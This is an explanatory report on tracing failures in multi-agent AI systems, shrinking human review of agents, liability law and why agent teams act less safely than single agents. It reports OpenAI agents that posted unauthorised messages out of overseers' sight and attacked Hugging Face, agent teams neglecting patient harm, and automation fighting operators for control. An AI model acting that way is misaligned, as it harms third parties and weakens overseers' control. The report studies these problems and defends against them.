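Zhang and colleagues also built Who&When, the first widely used test of automatic tracing. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems of agents trying to answer questions that required web searches and other tools. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run. The researchers then gave language models the whole log at once, showed them one step at a time, or repeatedly asked them which half contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5 per cent for naming the agent and 14.2 per cent for naming the step. On the longer logs from Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents, no method found the right step more than 8.77 per cent of the time.

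Results have improved a lot since then. In *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026) found the right step in 32.8 per cent of the 58 runs from hand-designed teams and 50 per cent of the 126 from automatically assembled teams, or about 45 per cent of the whole benchmark.

Better models can apparently do about as well without a special method. Liao and colleagues used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) prompted several newer models directly, and the best did slightly better than Liao and colleagues' method. The 2026 paper's percentages correspond to 11 of 28 hand-designed runs and 33 of 63 others, so it seems to have used about half the benchmark. With so few runs, two or three more correct answers could change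 the ranking.

| Test | Failed runs | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, best results in 2025 | 184 | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Who&When, hand-designed team, Liao and colleagues | 58 | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Who&When, assembled teams, Liao and colleagues | 126 | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Who&When, hand-designed team, best newer model asked directly | about 28 | 82.1% | 39.3% |
| Who&When, assembled teams, best newer model asked directly | about 63 | 66.7% | 52.4% |
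| TraceElephant, full logs | 220 | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| TraceElephant, full logs and reruns | 220 | 66.7% | 33.3% |

Tracers score much higher at identifying the agent than the step, partly because a run has far fewer agents than steps. A tracer can also name the right agent while pointing to the wrong action. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* reports that GPT-4o named the right agent in 59.8 per cent of the hand-designed runs but the right step in only 6.9 per cent. The agent's name may be enough for a developer who wants to replace a weak agent, but repairing a faulty instruction requires finding the step.

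The last two rows of the table come from TraceElephant, a benchmark by Chen and colleagues. Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it had read, and Chen and colleagues judged that this made reliable tracing impossible in at least 21 per cent of its cases. For example, the output of an agent that reports the wrong city doesn't show whether the agent misread its instructions or faithfully followed wrong ones. TraceElephant therefore also records each agent's inputs, its settings and the design of the system. When the researchers hid this information, accuracy fell from 66 to 54 per cent for identifying the agent at fault and from 30 to 17 per cent for identifying the step. Companies that keep only their agents' messages lose much of the evidence they would need after a failure.

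Even with full logs, the tracer identified the wrong step more than two thirds of the time. It was also given the correct answer to the original task, which investigators often lack. Without that answer, it identified the right step in 26.1 per cent of runs.

### Experts disagree too

Tracing a failure is difficult partly because identifying the step that caused it is a matter of judgement. The experts who labelled Who&When were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled the doubtful cases through discussion. Chen and colleagues measured their experts' agreement before any discussion and found scores of 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

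In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) deliberately kept the disagreements between experts. Three experts each read the same 289 logs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that anyone marked, only 16.2 per cent were marked by all three experts, and 56.1 per cent were marked by just one. Some of these differences came from different ideas of how the agents should have done the job. For example, an expert who thinks the agents should have searched the web first will see their decision to write code as a mistake, while another will find it reasonable.

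In and colleagues conclude that models had scored badly on earlier tests because those tests allowed only one right answer. They asked each model three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and compared this with the experts' ranking. On a scale where a perfect match scores 1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.79 for the shorter runs and 0.44 for the longer, hand-designed ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random guesses. The result for the shorter runs supports their argument. On the longer runs, the models were still far from the experts' ranking, so the single-answer format can't fully explain the earlier low scores.

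Combining models from different companies raised the score for long runs to as much as 0.50. A team that uses automatic tracing would probably do better to collect a short list of suspect steps from several models than to rely on one model's answer.

### High scores that don't show real tracing

Labelling logs by hand is slow. The experts who did it for In and colleagues spent about half an hour on each hand-designed run. Some researchers have therefore built larger benchmarks by planting an error in a run, so they know the answer in advance. Xu and Gao (2026) show in *Auditing Failure Attribution* that this can make the test far too easy.

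They examined Who&When Pro, a benchmark with 6,257 text logs of this kind, 311 of which came from ALFAgent, an agent that plays text games. Because of how the benchmark's designers had planted the errors, ALFAgent's written reasoning almost always stopped at the faulty step. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning identified the faulty step in 310 of the 311 runs, compared with 58.8 per cent for GPT-4.1, which read the whole log.

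Models that Xu and Gao trained on these logs were at least 99.7 per cent accurate. When the researchers added plausible reasoning to the steps after the error, without moving the error, the trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points. Models without this training lost at most 9 points. The trained models had learned to find where the text stopped, which would not help a company whose agents keep writing after a mistake.

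The wording of a planted error can also reveal it. In another 3,276 logs, from a system called smolagents, a simple program found 95.2 per cent of the errors by counting the words in each step, without comparing any step with earlier ones. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves single-agent runs out of its test on Who&When Pro because tracing on them is "nearly saturated". Clues like these may partly explain that near-saturation.

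Failures that agents cause themselves are a fairer test than planted errors. AFTraj, another benchmark that Xu and Gao examined, has 108 planted errors and 55 natural failures. The word-counting program found 65.7 per cent of the planted errors but only 20 per cent of the natural failures. GPT-4.1 found 48.1 per cent of the planted errors and 54.5 per cent of the natural failures. The two tied overall, but a different mix of planted and natural cases would have put one of them ahead.

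This result also makes one of Zheng and colleagues' findings harder to interpret. They trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small language models as the models read the Who&When logs. With Qwen 7B, the classifier found the right step in 47.6 per cent of the runs from assembled teams, but the model itself named it at most 14.3 per cent of the time. Zheng and colleagues infer that the models contain information about the error that doesn't appear in their answers. They may be right, but a classifier trained on labelled examples can also pick up superficial clues. On AFTraj, a similar classifier found 77.8 per cent of planted errors but only 30.9 per cent of natural ones.

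### Rebuilding the chain of dependence

Liao and colleagues' method treats a log as a network of steps that use each other's results. Suppose a team of agents has to work out the cost of a four-night hotel stay:

1. One agent finds the price, $200 a night, which is correct.
2. Another reads the dates and reports five nights, which is wrong.
3. A third multiplies the two and gets $1,000.
4. A fourth looks up train times.
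5. The last agent reports a hotel bill of $1,000.

The method starts from step 5, where the wrong answer appears, and works backwards through the information each step used. Step 5 used step 3, which used steps 1 and 2. The answer didn't depend on the train times, so the method excludes step 4. A language model then goes forward through the remaining steps and labels each one as introducing, passing on, changing or correcting an error. Step 2 introduced the error, and step 3 passed it on. The model then judges whether correcting step 2 would have led to the right answer. With four nights, the bill comes to $800, so step 2 is the decisive error.

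Some failures involve no wrong fact to trace, such as when agents keep repeating a search that never works. The method looks for these loops separately and selects the earliest step that started the repetition or kept it going. Removing the search for errors that spread cut accuracy on the hand-designed runs from 32.8 to 1.7 per cent, and removing the search for loops cut accuracy on the assembled teams' runs from 50 to 33.3 per cent.

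The method depends on the model's judgement of what would have happened, since nobody runs the corrected version. It also needs rules for assigning responsibility, which are partly conventions. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which uses a similar method, describes a run in which the answer had to be within a five-minute walk. A coordinator was handling this requirement at step 14, a web-browsing agent overlooked it at step 16, and the failure appeared at step 19. It is unclear from the log whether the coordinator should have stated the requirement more clearly or the browsing agent should have paid more attention. When a run gets stuck in a loop, Wang and colleagues blame the coordinator if it keeps giving the same order after repeated errors, and the agent carrying out the orders if the coordinator tries new approaches and they all fail. This rule is sensible,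 but a company that divides work differently might need another.

### Running the system again with one step changed

Correcting a suspected cause and rerunning the system from that point is a more direct test. Chen and colleagues supplied a working copy of the system with each log so that a tracer could do this. An agent read the log, proposed suspect steps and reran the system from those steps to check them. This raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 per cent, or about seven more correct answers in 220 runs.

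The gain may be so small because a rerun changes more than the step under test. Xia, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Broke the System?*, point out that altering one step often changes later prompts, tool results and how the agents coordinate. If the rerun succeeds, the correction may have worked, or the agents may have happened to take a different route that avoided the problem.

Language models can also produce different outputs from the same input. Suppose the original system, restarted from the suspect step, would succeed 30 per cent of the time without a correction and 60 per cent of the time with one. A single successful rerun would be weak evidence that the step caused the failure, because three in ten would have succeeded anyway, and a single failed rerun wouldn't rule out the step, because four in ten corrected runs still fail. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference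 by the usual statistical standard, an investigator would need about 40 reruns of each version, and would have to do the same for every other suspect step.

In such a system, an error can be more or less decisive. The correction in this example doubles the chance of success but doesn't guarantee it. Many failures also happen in settings that nobody can recreate. An investigator can copy a company's test system, but not the prices, websites and customers the agents were dealing with when the failure happened.

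### What each organisation can log, inspect and stop

Finding the faulty agent doesn't always show who is responsible for it. Reid and colleagues list several reasons, including that agents may act through an account several people share, or that one agent may serve many people without recording whose task it was doing. A company can prevent these problems by giving each agent its own account and a named owner. It has much less control over agents that belong to others, so Reid and colleagues' report for the Australian government sorts systems into three tiers by who has authority over the agents.

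| | One organisation governs every agent | Several organisations share rules | No common authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | The whole chain of actions and messages | Its own agents; the full chain only if members join their logs | Its own agents; others may have no verifiable identity |
| Inspect | Any agent's settings, inputs and written reasoning | Its own agents; others only as far as the agreement allows | Its own agents; it should treat all others as untrusted |
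| Stop | Any agent, including those that other agents started | Its own agents; the shared platform may be able to suspend others | Its own agents only |

An insurer that runs all the agents in its claims department governs the whole system. It can pause the work, withdraw an agent's access or undo a change. But if a customer uses their own agent to make a claim, the insurer no longer governs the whole system, even if nothing on its side has changed.

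Companies that trade through a shared marketplace can see only part of any failure that involves several of them. To reconstruct the whole failure, they need a common system for identifying agents and a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. Reid and colleagues suggest that each company sign its part of the log cryptographically. A signature stops the company from later giving a different account, though it doesn't prove that an action happened.

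One of their examples shows that cause and responsibility are separate questions. A company lets its purchasing agent spend up to $20,000 on server hardware in an online marketplace. During several days of negotiation, the manager realises the limit should have been $10,000 and lowers it. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new one. The manager's mistake came first, and correcting it would have prevented the problem, so under the earliest-step rule, the failure traces to the manager. The more useful repair is to make the agent check its limit again before it commits. Whichever step is blamed, the company can't cancel the deal on its own, because the seller has already relied on it, and must go through the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period before deals become final would have given the manager time to step in.

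On the open internet, an agent may have no identifiable owner. Reid and colleagues cite security researchers who could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. If an agent copies itself onto outside computers, nobody has the authority to shut down all the copies. Each organisation can only limit how many agents it runs and how much they spend, and refuse to trust other agents.

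The Hugging Face attack crossed these tiers. OpenAI governed all the attacking agents and could have stopped any of them. Hugging Face could record what the agents did on its servers and cut off their access, but it couldn't tell whose they were.

### How the law assigns blame

Courts may have to decide who pays even when nobody can identify a decisive step. American law has dealt with a version of this problem for over a century. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire started by a railway engine merged with other fires and burned the plaintiff's property. The railway could argue that the other fires would have destroyed the property anyway, but the Minnesota Supreme Court held that it was still liable if its fire was a substantial factor in the damage. By the same reasoning, two companies whose agents each made a mistake sufficient to cause the failure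 could not both escape liability by blaming the other.

Much of the law on accidents is based on negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care against a foreseeable harm. California's suit against OpenAI, filed on 16 November 2026, relies on similar ideas. The state alleges that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). If the court accepts this approach, it may not matter much which of the 700 or so agents did what. It would matter more what OpenAI's staff knew, and they had come across the agents' unauthorised messages at least three times before the attack.

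The draft SAFE AI Act, which members of the US Congress are discussing, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). If the final text required no proof of carelessness, this would be strict liability, meaning that whoever causes the harm pays for it, however careful they were. OpenAI both developed and ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face, but often one company develops the model and another, the deployer, connects it to customers, suppliers and other agents. In those cases, lawmakers would have to decide whether the deployer should be strictly liable too.

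Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) gives an economic argument that supports holding companies strictly liable for the harm their agents cause. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it has no reason to limit how much of the risky activity it does. Suppose a company's agents earn it $60,000 a year but, despite every reasonable precaution, cause outsiders an average of $100,000 a year in losses. Under negligence, the company keeps the agents running and the outsiders bear the losses. Strict liability would make the company pay for those losses, so it would lose $40,000 a year and switch the agents off.

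The same analysis contains an argument against strict liability, because victims can also affect the risk. A supplier that expects full compensation for every bad order has little reason to limit how many orders its agent accepts from other companies' agents. Denying compensation to careless victims would encourage the supplier to check its orders, but not to accept fewer. Strict liability for deployers is therefore easier to defend when the victim is a bystander than when both sides chose to connect their agents and profit from the speed.

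Even under strict liability, a court would need to know whose agents caused the harm, though it would no longer have to ask whether the deployer had been careful. Companies that share rules can agree in advance how to divide losses that nobody can trace, but a victim of unidentified agents on the open internet may have nobody to sue.

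## What human oversight contributes and what is lost as it shrinks

A person who checks AI agents helps in several ways, and a system can lose some of that help while the person still sits at the screen. The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and many developers tell their customers to review what agents do. A company whose agents have caused damage will usually want to show that a person was checking them.

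### What a person in the loop can supply

Requiring human approval slows the spread of an error even if the reviewer has no skill at catching errors, because an agent can't pass an error on while it waits. This gives people time to act. The wait alone doesn't reduce the number of agents that the error eventually reaches, since it lengthens each round without changing how much the error grows per round. But without the delay, a cascade is larger by the time somebody notices it. For example, an error that doubles every round has about a thousand copies after ten rounds. That takes ten hours at one round an hour, but at one round a second it takes ten seconds, which is too little time for anyone to respond.

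A person may also know something that isn't in the system. A warehouse manager who sees full shelves can reject an order for more stock, even if every figure in the pipeline supports it. The reviewing agents in Xie and colleagues' experiments apparently had no outside information, and an outdated notice spread despite their review. When nobody brings in facts from outside, a shared error is more likely to spread and can last until the damage becomes obvious. A manager who reads only the agents' own summary of the stock doesn't add any outside facts.

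A person who spots a problem also needs the authority and means to stop the system. OpenAI's staff came across their agents' unauthorised message board before the attack on Hugging Face, but nobody stopped the test. A cascade lasts longer when the people who see it have to persuade someone else to act.

People and language models both make mistakes, but not always the same ones. Suppose an agent misses one error in ten, and so does the person who checks its work. If they miss errors independently, only one in a hundred gets past both. If a copy of the agent replaces the person and misses exactly the same errors as the original, one in ten gets through. A cascade is then ten times as likely to start, even though the copy is as accurate as the person was.

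Working knowledge of the system matters most after something has gone wrong. In October 2025, for example, Amazon's engineers had to work out for themselves how to revive the server manager. If nobody has that knowledge, cascades may be no more frequent, but they will last longer.

A company that gives up human approval can still use a timer to impose a delay and a circuit breaker to stop a system faster than any person could. The outside information people bring and their skill in recovering from failures are harder to replace.

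### How much one person can review

Suppose a company runs 50 agents, and each takes 12 consequential actions an hour, such as changing a price or sending an order. That makes 600 actions an hour. A reviewer who spends 90 seconds on each action can check 40 an hour, just under 7 per cent. Checking them all would take 15 reviewers, about one for every three agents.

Xie and colleagues' model gives a rough idea of how far partial review would slow a false claim. As before, β is the chance of adopting a claim from one message, and δ is the chance of dropping it in a given round. A check that blocks a fraction h of the false messages multiplies β by (1 − h). When five agents all read one another, each message has four readers, so the claim stops growing only if

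4β(1 − h) < δ

With their estimates of β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025, h must exceed 1 − 0.025/1.48, or about 98.3 per cent.

| Check on messages between the five agents | False messages blocked | Early growth per round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 2.46 times |
| People see 40 in every 600 and make no mistakes | 6.7% | 2.36 times |
| People see half and make no mistakes | 50% | 1.72 times |
| People see all of them and catch nine in ten false ones | 90% | 1.12 times |
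| The level needed to stop growth | 98.3% | 1.00 times |

This is only an illustration, because the estimates come from a meaningless codeword and real agents will often drop a false claim without help. If they did so in one round out of five (δ = 0.2), a check would need to block only about 86 per cent. Still, a reviewer who reads a random 7 per cent of the messages between closely connected agents will barely slow a claim that the agents readily believe.

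Random review is much better at finding a common fault than at blocking individual errors. If 5 per cent of the 600 actions share the same fault, a reviewer who looks at 40 of them has a nearly nine in ten chance of seeing at least one faulty action within the hour. The reviewer must then recognise the fault and be able to stop the other agents, including those whose work nobody has read.

### Evidence that people are checking less

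Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the "approval fatigue" that followed, in which people stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. Most of the commands are probably safe, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness.

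Better evidence comes from an experiment in which a research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study, and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers and perhaps less reason to stay alert. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to make an automated check the default for many customers in place of these requests.

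The automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89.0 per cent. The testers caught only six of the 116 it missed, or about 5 per cent. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the machine's. Using both checks would have raised the share of blocked commands to 89.6 per cent. In this experiment, people added very little of the protection that a second checker with different mistakes is supposed to give.

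Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had at some point switched off Claude Code's approval requests or told it not to ask again about shell commands, which can change almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval requests switched off.

But people can approve fewer steps without paying less attention. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced users approved fewer steps but monitored the agent and interrupted it more often when something looked unusual.

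Changes in companies' code review are easier to measure, because the software that stores the code records who commented on what. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the number of proposed code changes rose to 3.1 times its earlier level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. The share of changes that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 per cent. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent.

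Together, these figures suggest that for every 100 changes at the start, people commented on about 39 and left about 11 unreviewed. By the end, there were about 310 changes for every 100 at the start, and people commented on about 65 of them and left about 99 unreviewed. People were commenting on more changes than before, but about nine times as many changes passed without any person looking at them.

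*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a similar pattern in publicly available code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36 per cent of their earlier level for changes with signs of AI use, and to 46 per cent for other changes. Over the same period, the typical regular contributor began submitting about 2.8 times as much code. These figures cover slightly different groups, but they suggest that reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, spread over far more code. Accounts that submitted hundreds of changes a quarter with automated tools received the least attention. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but fewer than 30 per cent by mid-2026.

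Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 suggest that people there remain more involved. Huxiu's *AI 开始“自我改进”，我们真的完了……吗？* (2026) reports that AI completed 91.3 per cent of the lab's code changes as of September, but that only 11.9 per cent of the changes merged into its code needed fewer than three rounds of human instruction. For the other 88.1 per cent, people set the direction, made repeated corrections or rewrote important parts. These figures measure how much people steer the work rather than how much they check it, since an engineer can give an agent five instructions without ever reading the code it produces.

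None of this shows that thinner review has already caused more failures. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of changes that engineers later reversed didn't rise, and neither did the share of authors who soon had to fix a bug. But these measures mostly detect ordinary mistakes that somebody notices quickly. A cascade that happens once in several years could become twice as likely without visibly affecting either measure.

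### Losing the skill to take over

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation leaves operators less prepared to take over in the rare, difficult cases it can't handle. As a system does more by itself, operators get less practice and know less about what it is doing. For example, an engineer who deals with 200 incidents a year gets practice almost every working day. If automation takes over 98 per cent of them, the engineer handles about one every three months, and it will probably be a hard one.

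Recent experiments support parts of this argument. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised trials by Shen and Tamkin (2026) in which developers learned a new programming library with or without AI. Those who used AI were worse at understanding concepts, reading code and finding bugs, and on average they weren't significantly faster. A 2025 study by Kosmyna and colleagues found that people who wrote essays with a language model remembered less of them and felt less ownership of the text. Both studies are about failing to learn something, and neither measured how quickly an experienced engineer loses a skill, which was closer to Bainbridge's concern.

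Staff at AI companies have described losing awareness of their own work. Bodkin and colleagues quote an Anthropic employee who said that on some days everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Daniel Selsam, an OpenAI researcher, wrote that he barely looks at raw code. These are individual remarks, but they come from people who build the most capable agents.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) claims that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal, follow a fast stream of plans and actions, and judge whether each step is safe. Few people can keep this up, so most fall back on shortcuts. Experienced developers, for instance, assume that an agent will do what its plan says, or that code must be correct if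 it passes its tests. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes these shortcuts more dangerous.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop that could make the problem worse with each new model. A tired reviewer approves explanations that sound confident and are easy to skim. If the developer counts each approval as a success and trains the next model on it, that model will produce more such explanations, and reviewers will scrutinise them even less. Each step is plausible, and other research has found that people prefer models that flatter them, but nobody has yet measured the whole loop.

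One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine only gives users pages to evaluate, whereas an agent acts, and the user has to follow its plan as it unfolds. The experienced Claude Code users who interrupted more often seem to have learned where to direct their attention, which is some evidence that people do adapt. The report doesn't make clear how many of those interruptions prevented a mistake.

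Some of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose would be easy to try. Reviewers could write down their own decision before seeing the agent's, so that its answer doesn't influence theirs. They could approve a finished batch of related actions instead of each one separately, and regularly do the underlying work without AI. A company could also plant known errors to find out how many its reviewers catch, much as Anthropic's experiment did. Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers might use the results to monitor or punish staff, which would give reviewers a reason to reject too much.

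Bodkin and colleagues instead propose testing understanding directly with a "comprehension audit", in which an outside expert asks the people responsible for a piece of AI research to explain it without help from AI. If they can't, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until they can. Auditing a random sample would be enough to detect widespread problems. If people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. But no leading laboratory has tried the idea, and a laboratory under commercial pressure would have good reason to lower the pass mark.

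### Agents as first responders

Most companies that run online services have engineers take turns being on call to answer alerts at any hour. Tane (2026), in *On-Call Is Now Theatre*, argues that agents should answer these alerts first and call a person only for a problem they can't solve. Tane points out that companies set alerts to go off late to avoid waking engineers too often. Agents are cheap to run, so they could investigate thousands of faint signals, such as a queue slightly longer than usual for a Tuesday, and deal with many problems before customers notice. They could also test several explanations at once and give the engineer a proposed repair with supporting evidence.

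Tane is building a product based on this idea, but others already work in a similar way. In Anthropic's *Claude on call*, an engineer describes getting a message at 10 PM that about 44 tests on a new service weren't running. Investigating this would once have taken an hour. Instead, the engineer asked Claude, which found that the tests had disappeared when somebody changed a setting that morning.

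In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026) accepts that agents will resolve many incidents, but warns that when an incident is too complex for them, their attempted repairs could make the system worse. People would arrive only after several failed attempts, and would have to understand the original fault, the effects of each attempted repair and the behaviour of the agents, which might still be making changes. An agent has to be complex to deal with many kinds of fault, and that complexity makes its actions hard to predict. As an example, Hochstein cites the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, pursuing their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would.

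Aviation offers some support for this worry. *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025) summarises a study by Rayo and colleagues of 18 aircraft incidents and accidents. Automated systems sometimes counteracted the crew's attempts to regain control or hid faults in other automated systems. Some compensated for a fault until the aircraft was in an unusual state that was harder to recover from, then handed over control late and abruptly. Crews were central to resolving these problems. The study looked only at flights where something went wrong, so it can't show how many accidents the same automation prevented.

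Tane and Hochstein mainly disagree about how much weight rare incidents deserve. Suppose a company has 1,000 incidents a year, and engineers take an hour to resolve each one. Agents resolve 990 of them in ten minutes each and make the other ten worse. The agents save 825 hours on the 990, so total downtime would rise only if the other ten averaged more than 83 hours each. On these invented figures, Tane seems clearly right. But a single 80-hour outage can ruin a company that could easily survive 80 one-hour outages, and a long outage is also more likely to spread to other systems.

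Tane suggests that companies give an agent their noisiest alert for two weeks and count how often an engineer reaches a conclusion that the agent missed. This is a good test for ordinary incidents, but it would probably miss the kind that worries Hochstein. If one alert in a thousand leads to such an incident and a company gets 100 alerts in the two weeks, it has about a one in ten chance of seeing one.

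A company could get most of the benefit at lower risk by letting agents investigate freely but restricting what they can change. For instance, an agent might make only reversible repairs, and stop and call an engineer after two failed attempts. The engineer would also need a single switch that freezes all the agents, to avoid the fight for control that Hochstein fears. A limit on failed attempts won't help if an agent wrongly records a repair as successful. Tane prefers that the agent propose a code change and an engineer approve or reject it. This avoids some of the danger, but a tired engineer at 3 AM is likely to accept a tidy explanation.

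### Approving actions or setting limits

If people catch only one dangerous command in seven, asking them to approve each command may do little except annoy them. People can instead decide in advance what agents may do and let software enforce those limits, which don't weaken after fifty requests. Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, is designed never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's secrets outside the company. To take such an action, users must leave the mode or run the command themselves. TechTarget's *AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say* (2026) reports that security specialists also consider human approval insufficient when companies deploy thousands of agents.

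Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in automatic mode. People chose their own mode, and the two groups may have done different work, so the mode may not explain the whole difference. Still, these figures make it hard to argue that manual approval kept users safer.

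However, people don't always set sensible limits. About half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some shell commands run without approval, and many were so broad that they allowed almost anything. Limits also cover only the dangers that somebody thought of. For instance, nobody at OpenAI had anticipated that agents would leave messages on a service they all shared. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

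*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that the law should ban companies from running large swarms of agents because people can't keep up with them. Davenport thinks one person can supervise perhaps fewer than ten agents. A ban would preserve everything a human checker can contribute, but it would also rule out large groups that do harmless or valuable work. The number of agents is a poor measure of how much supervision they need. A reviewer who can judge 40 consequential actions an hour could fully check only three agents that each take 12 an hour, but could check 40 agents that each take one.

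People may contribute more by reviewing plans instead of individual actions. Claude Code users rejected 3 per cent of requests to run a command, but 39 per cent of the plans that the agent proposed before starting work. The users were evidently reading the plans, though they may have rejected some as unsuitable rather than dangerous. If each of the fifty agents submitted a plan every 90 minutes, one reviewer would see about 33 an hour and could read them all, provided a plan took no longer to judge than a single action. The reviewer could also compare each plan with facts that the agents don't have. An agent can still depart from an approved plan, and checking for that means following all 600 actions an hour.

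## Agents that check other agents

A checking agent could read all 600 actions an hour, which would otherwise take 15 human reviewers, without getting tired. In Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, an automated check blocked far more of them than people did, but it was looking for a known kind of danger in one command at a time. When Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice in teams of agents, the agents with a reviewing role did nothing to stop it.

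Agents that check each other can fail because none of them treats a problem as its own, or because they all make the same mistake.

### Teams that were less safe than one agent

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a team of agents makes the same safety choices as a single agent running on the same model. It used two programming tasks from an earlier study, *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

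The first task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment costs $4,000, discharge costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The instructions asked for a program that caught at least 95 per cent of cases and kept the average cost to $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, and treating only the 27 needed to reach 95 per cent costs an average of $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between catching cases and saving money. In the second task, they wrote a program to recommend 50 of 90 news articles, with similarly incompatible targets for avoiding misinformation and attracting views.

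In each team, a manager divided the program into eight parts and eight coders each wrote one. The coders shared files but couldn't message each other. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Claude models.

On the sepsis task, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, than for a single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On the news task, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on another task.

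The Mythos Preview teams did so badly that cost-cutting alone probably doesn't explain it. The best safeguards later raised their share of cases caught by 84 points, so without them the teams must have caught less than 16 per cent on average. A perfect classifier could have caught 50 per cent within the budget. Many of the teams' programs probably just worked poorly, and running the finished programs on the training data would have shown this.

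### Nobody's part of the program

Srinivasan and colleagues suspected diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group tends to do less about a problem because others could deal with it. Psychologists first studied it in bystanders who fail to help in an emergency.

The researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to check every agent's record for whether any agent had run the complete program on real data and whether any had noticed that the program was missing sepsis cases. If one had noticed, the model also recorded whether an agent tried to fix the problem, said that another agent should, argued that it needed no fix, or did nothing. The model had to support each positive label with a quotation. With Mythos Preview, teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, found harm less often, and were less likely to try to fix the harm they found.

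Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. When the researchers adjusted for whether agents tested, found harm and attempted a fix, the gap shrank to 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. This is good evidence for diffusion of responsibility, but not proof, because the researchers observed these behaviours and didn't control them. On the news task, the same adjustment reduced the gap by only 16 per cent, so something else was also making those teams less safe.

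Each coder's behaviour was sensible on its own. Developers train agents to stay within their instructions, and an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can also cause harm. But if all eight coders keep to their own parts, none of them checks the whole.

### Reviews, group chats and a safety lead

The researchers then tried to make the teams as safe as single agents. The table gives the average gain in safety score over the plain team, in percentage points.

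| Change to the team | Sepsis task | News task |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Written safety specification | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Named safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety lead and specification | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| One agent instead of a team | 24.1 | 12.4 |

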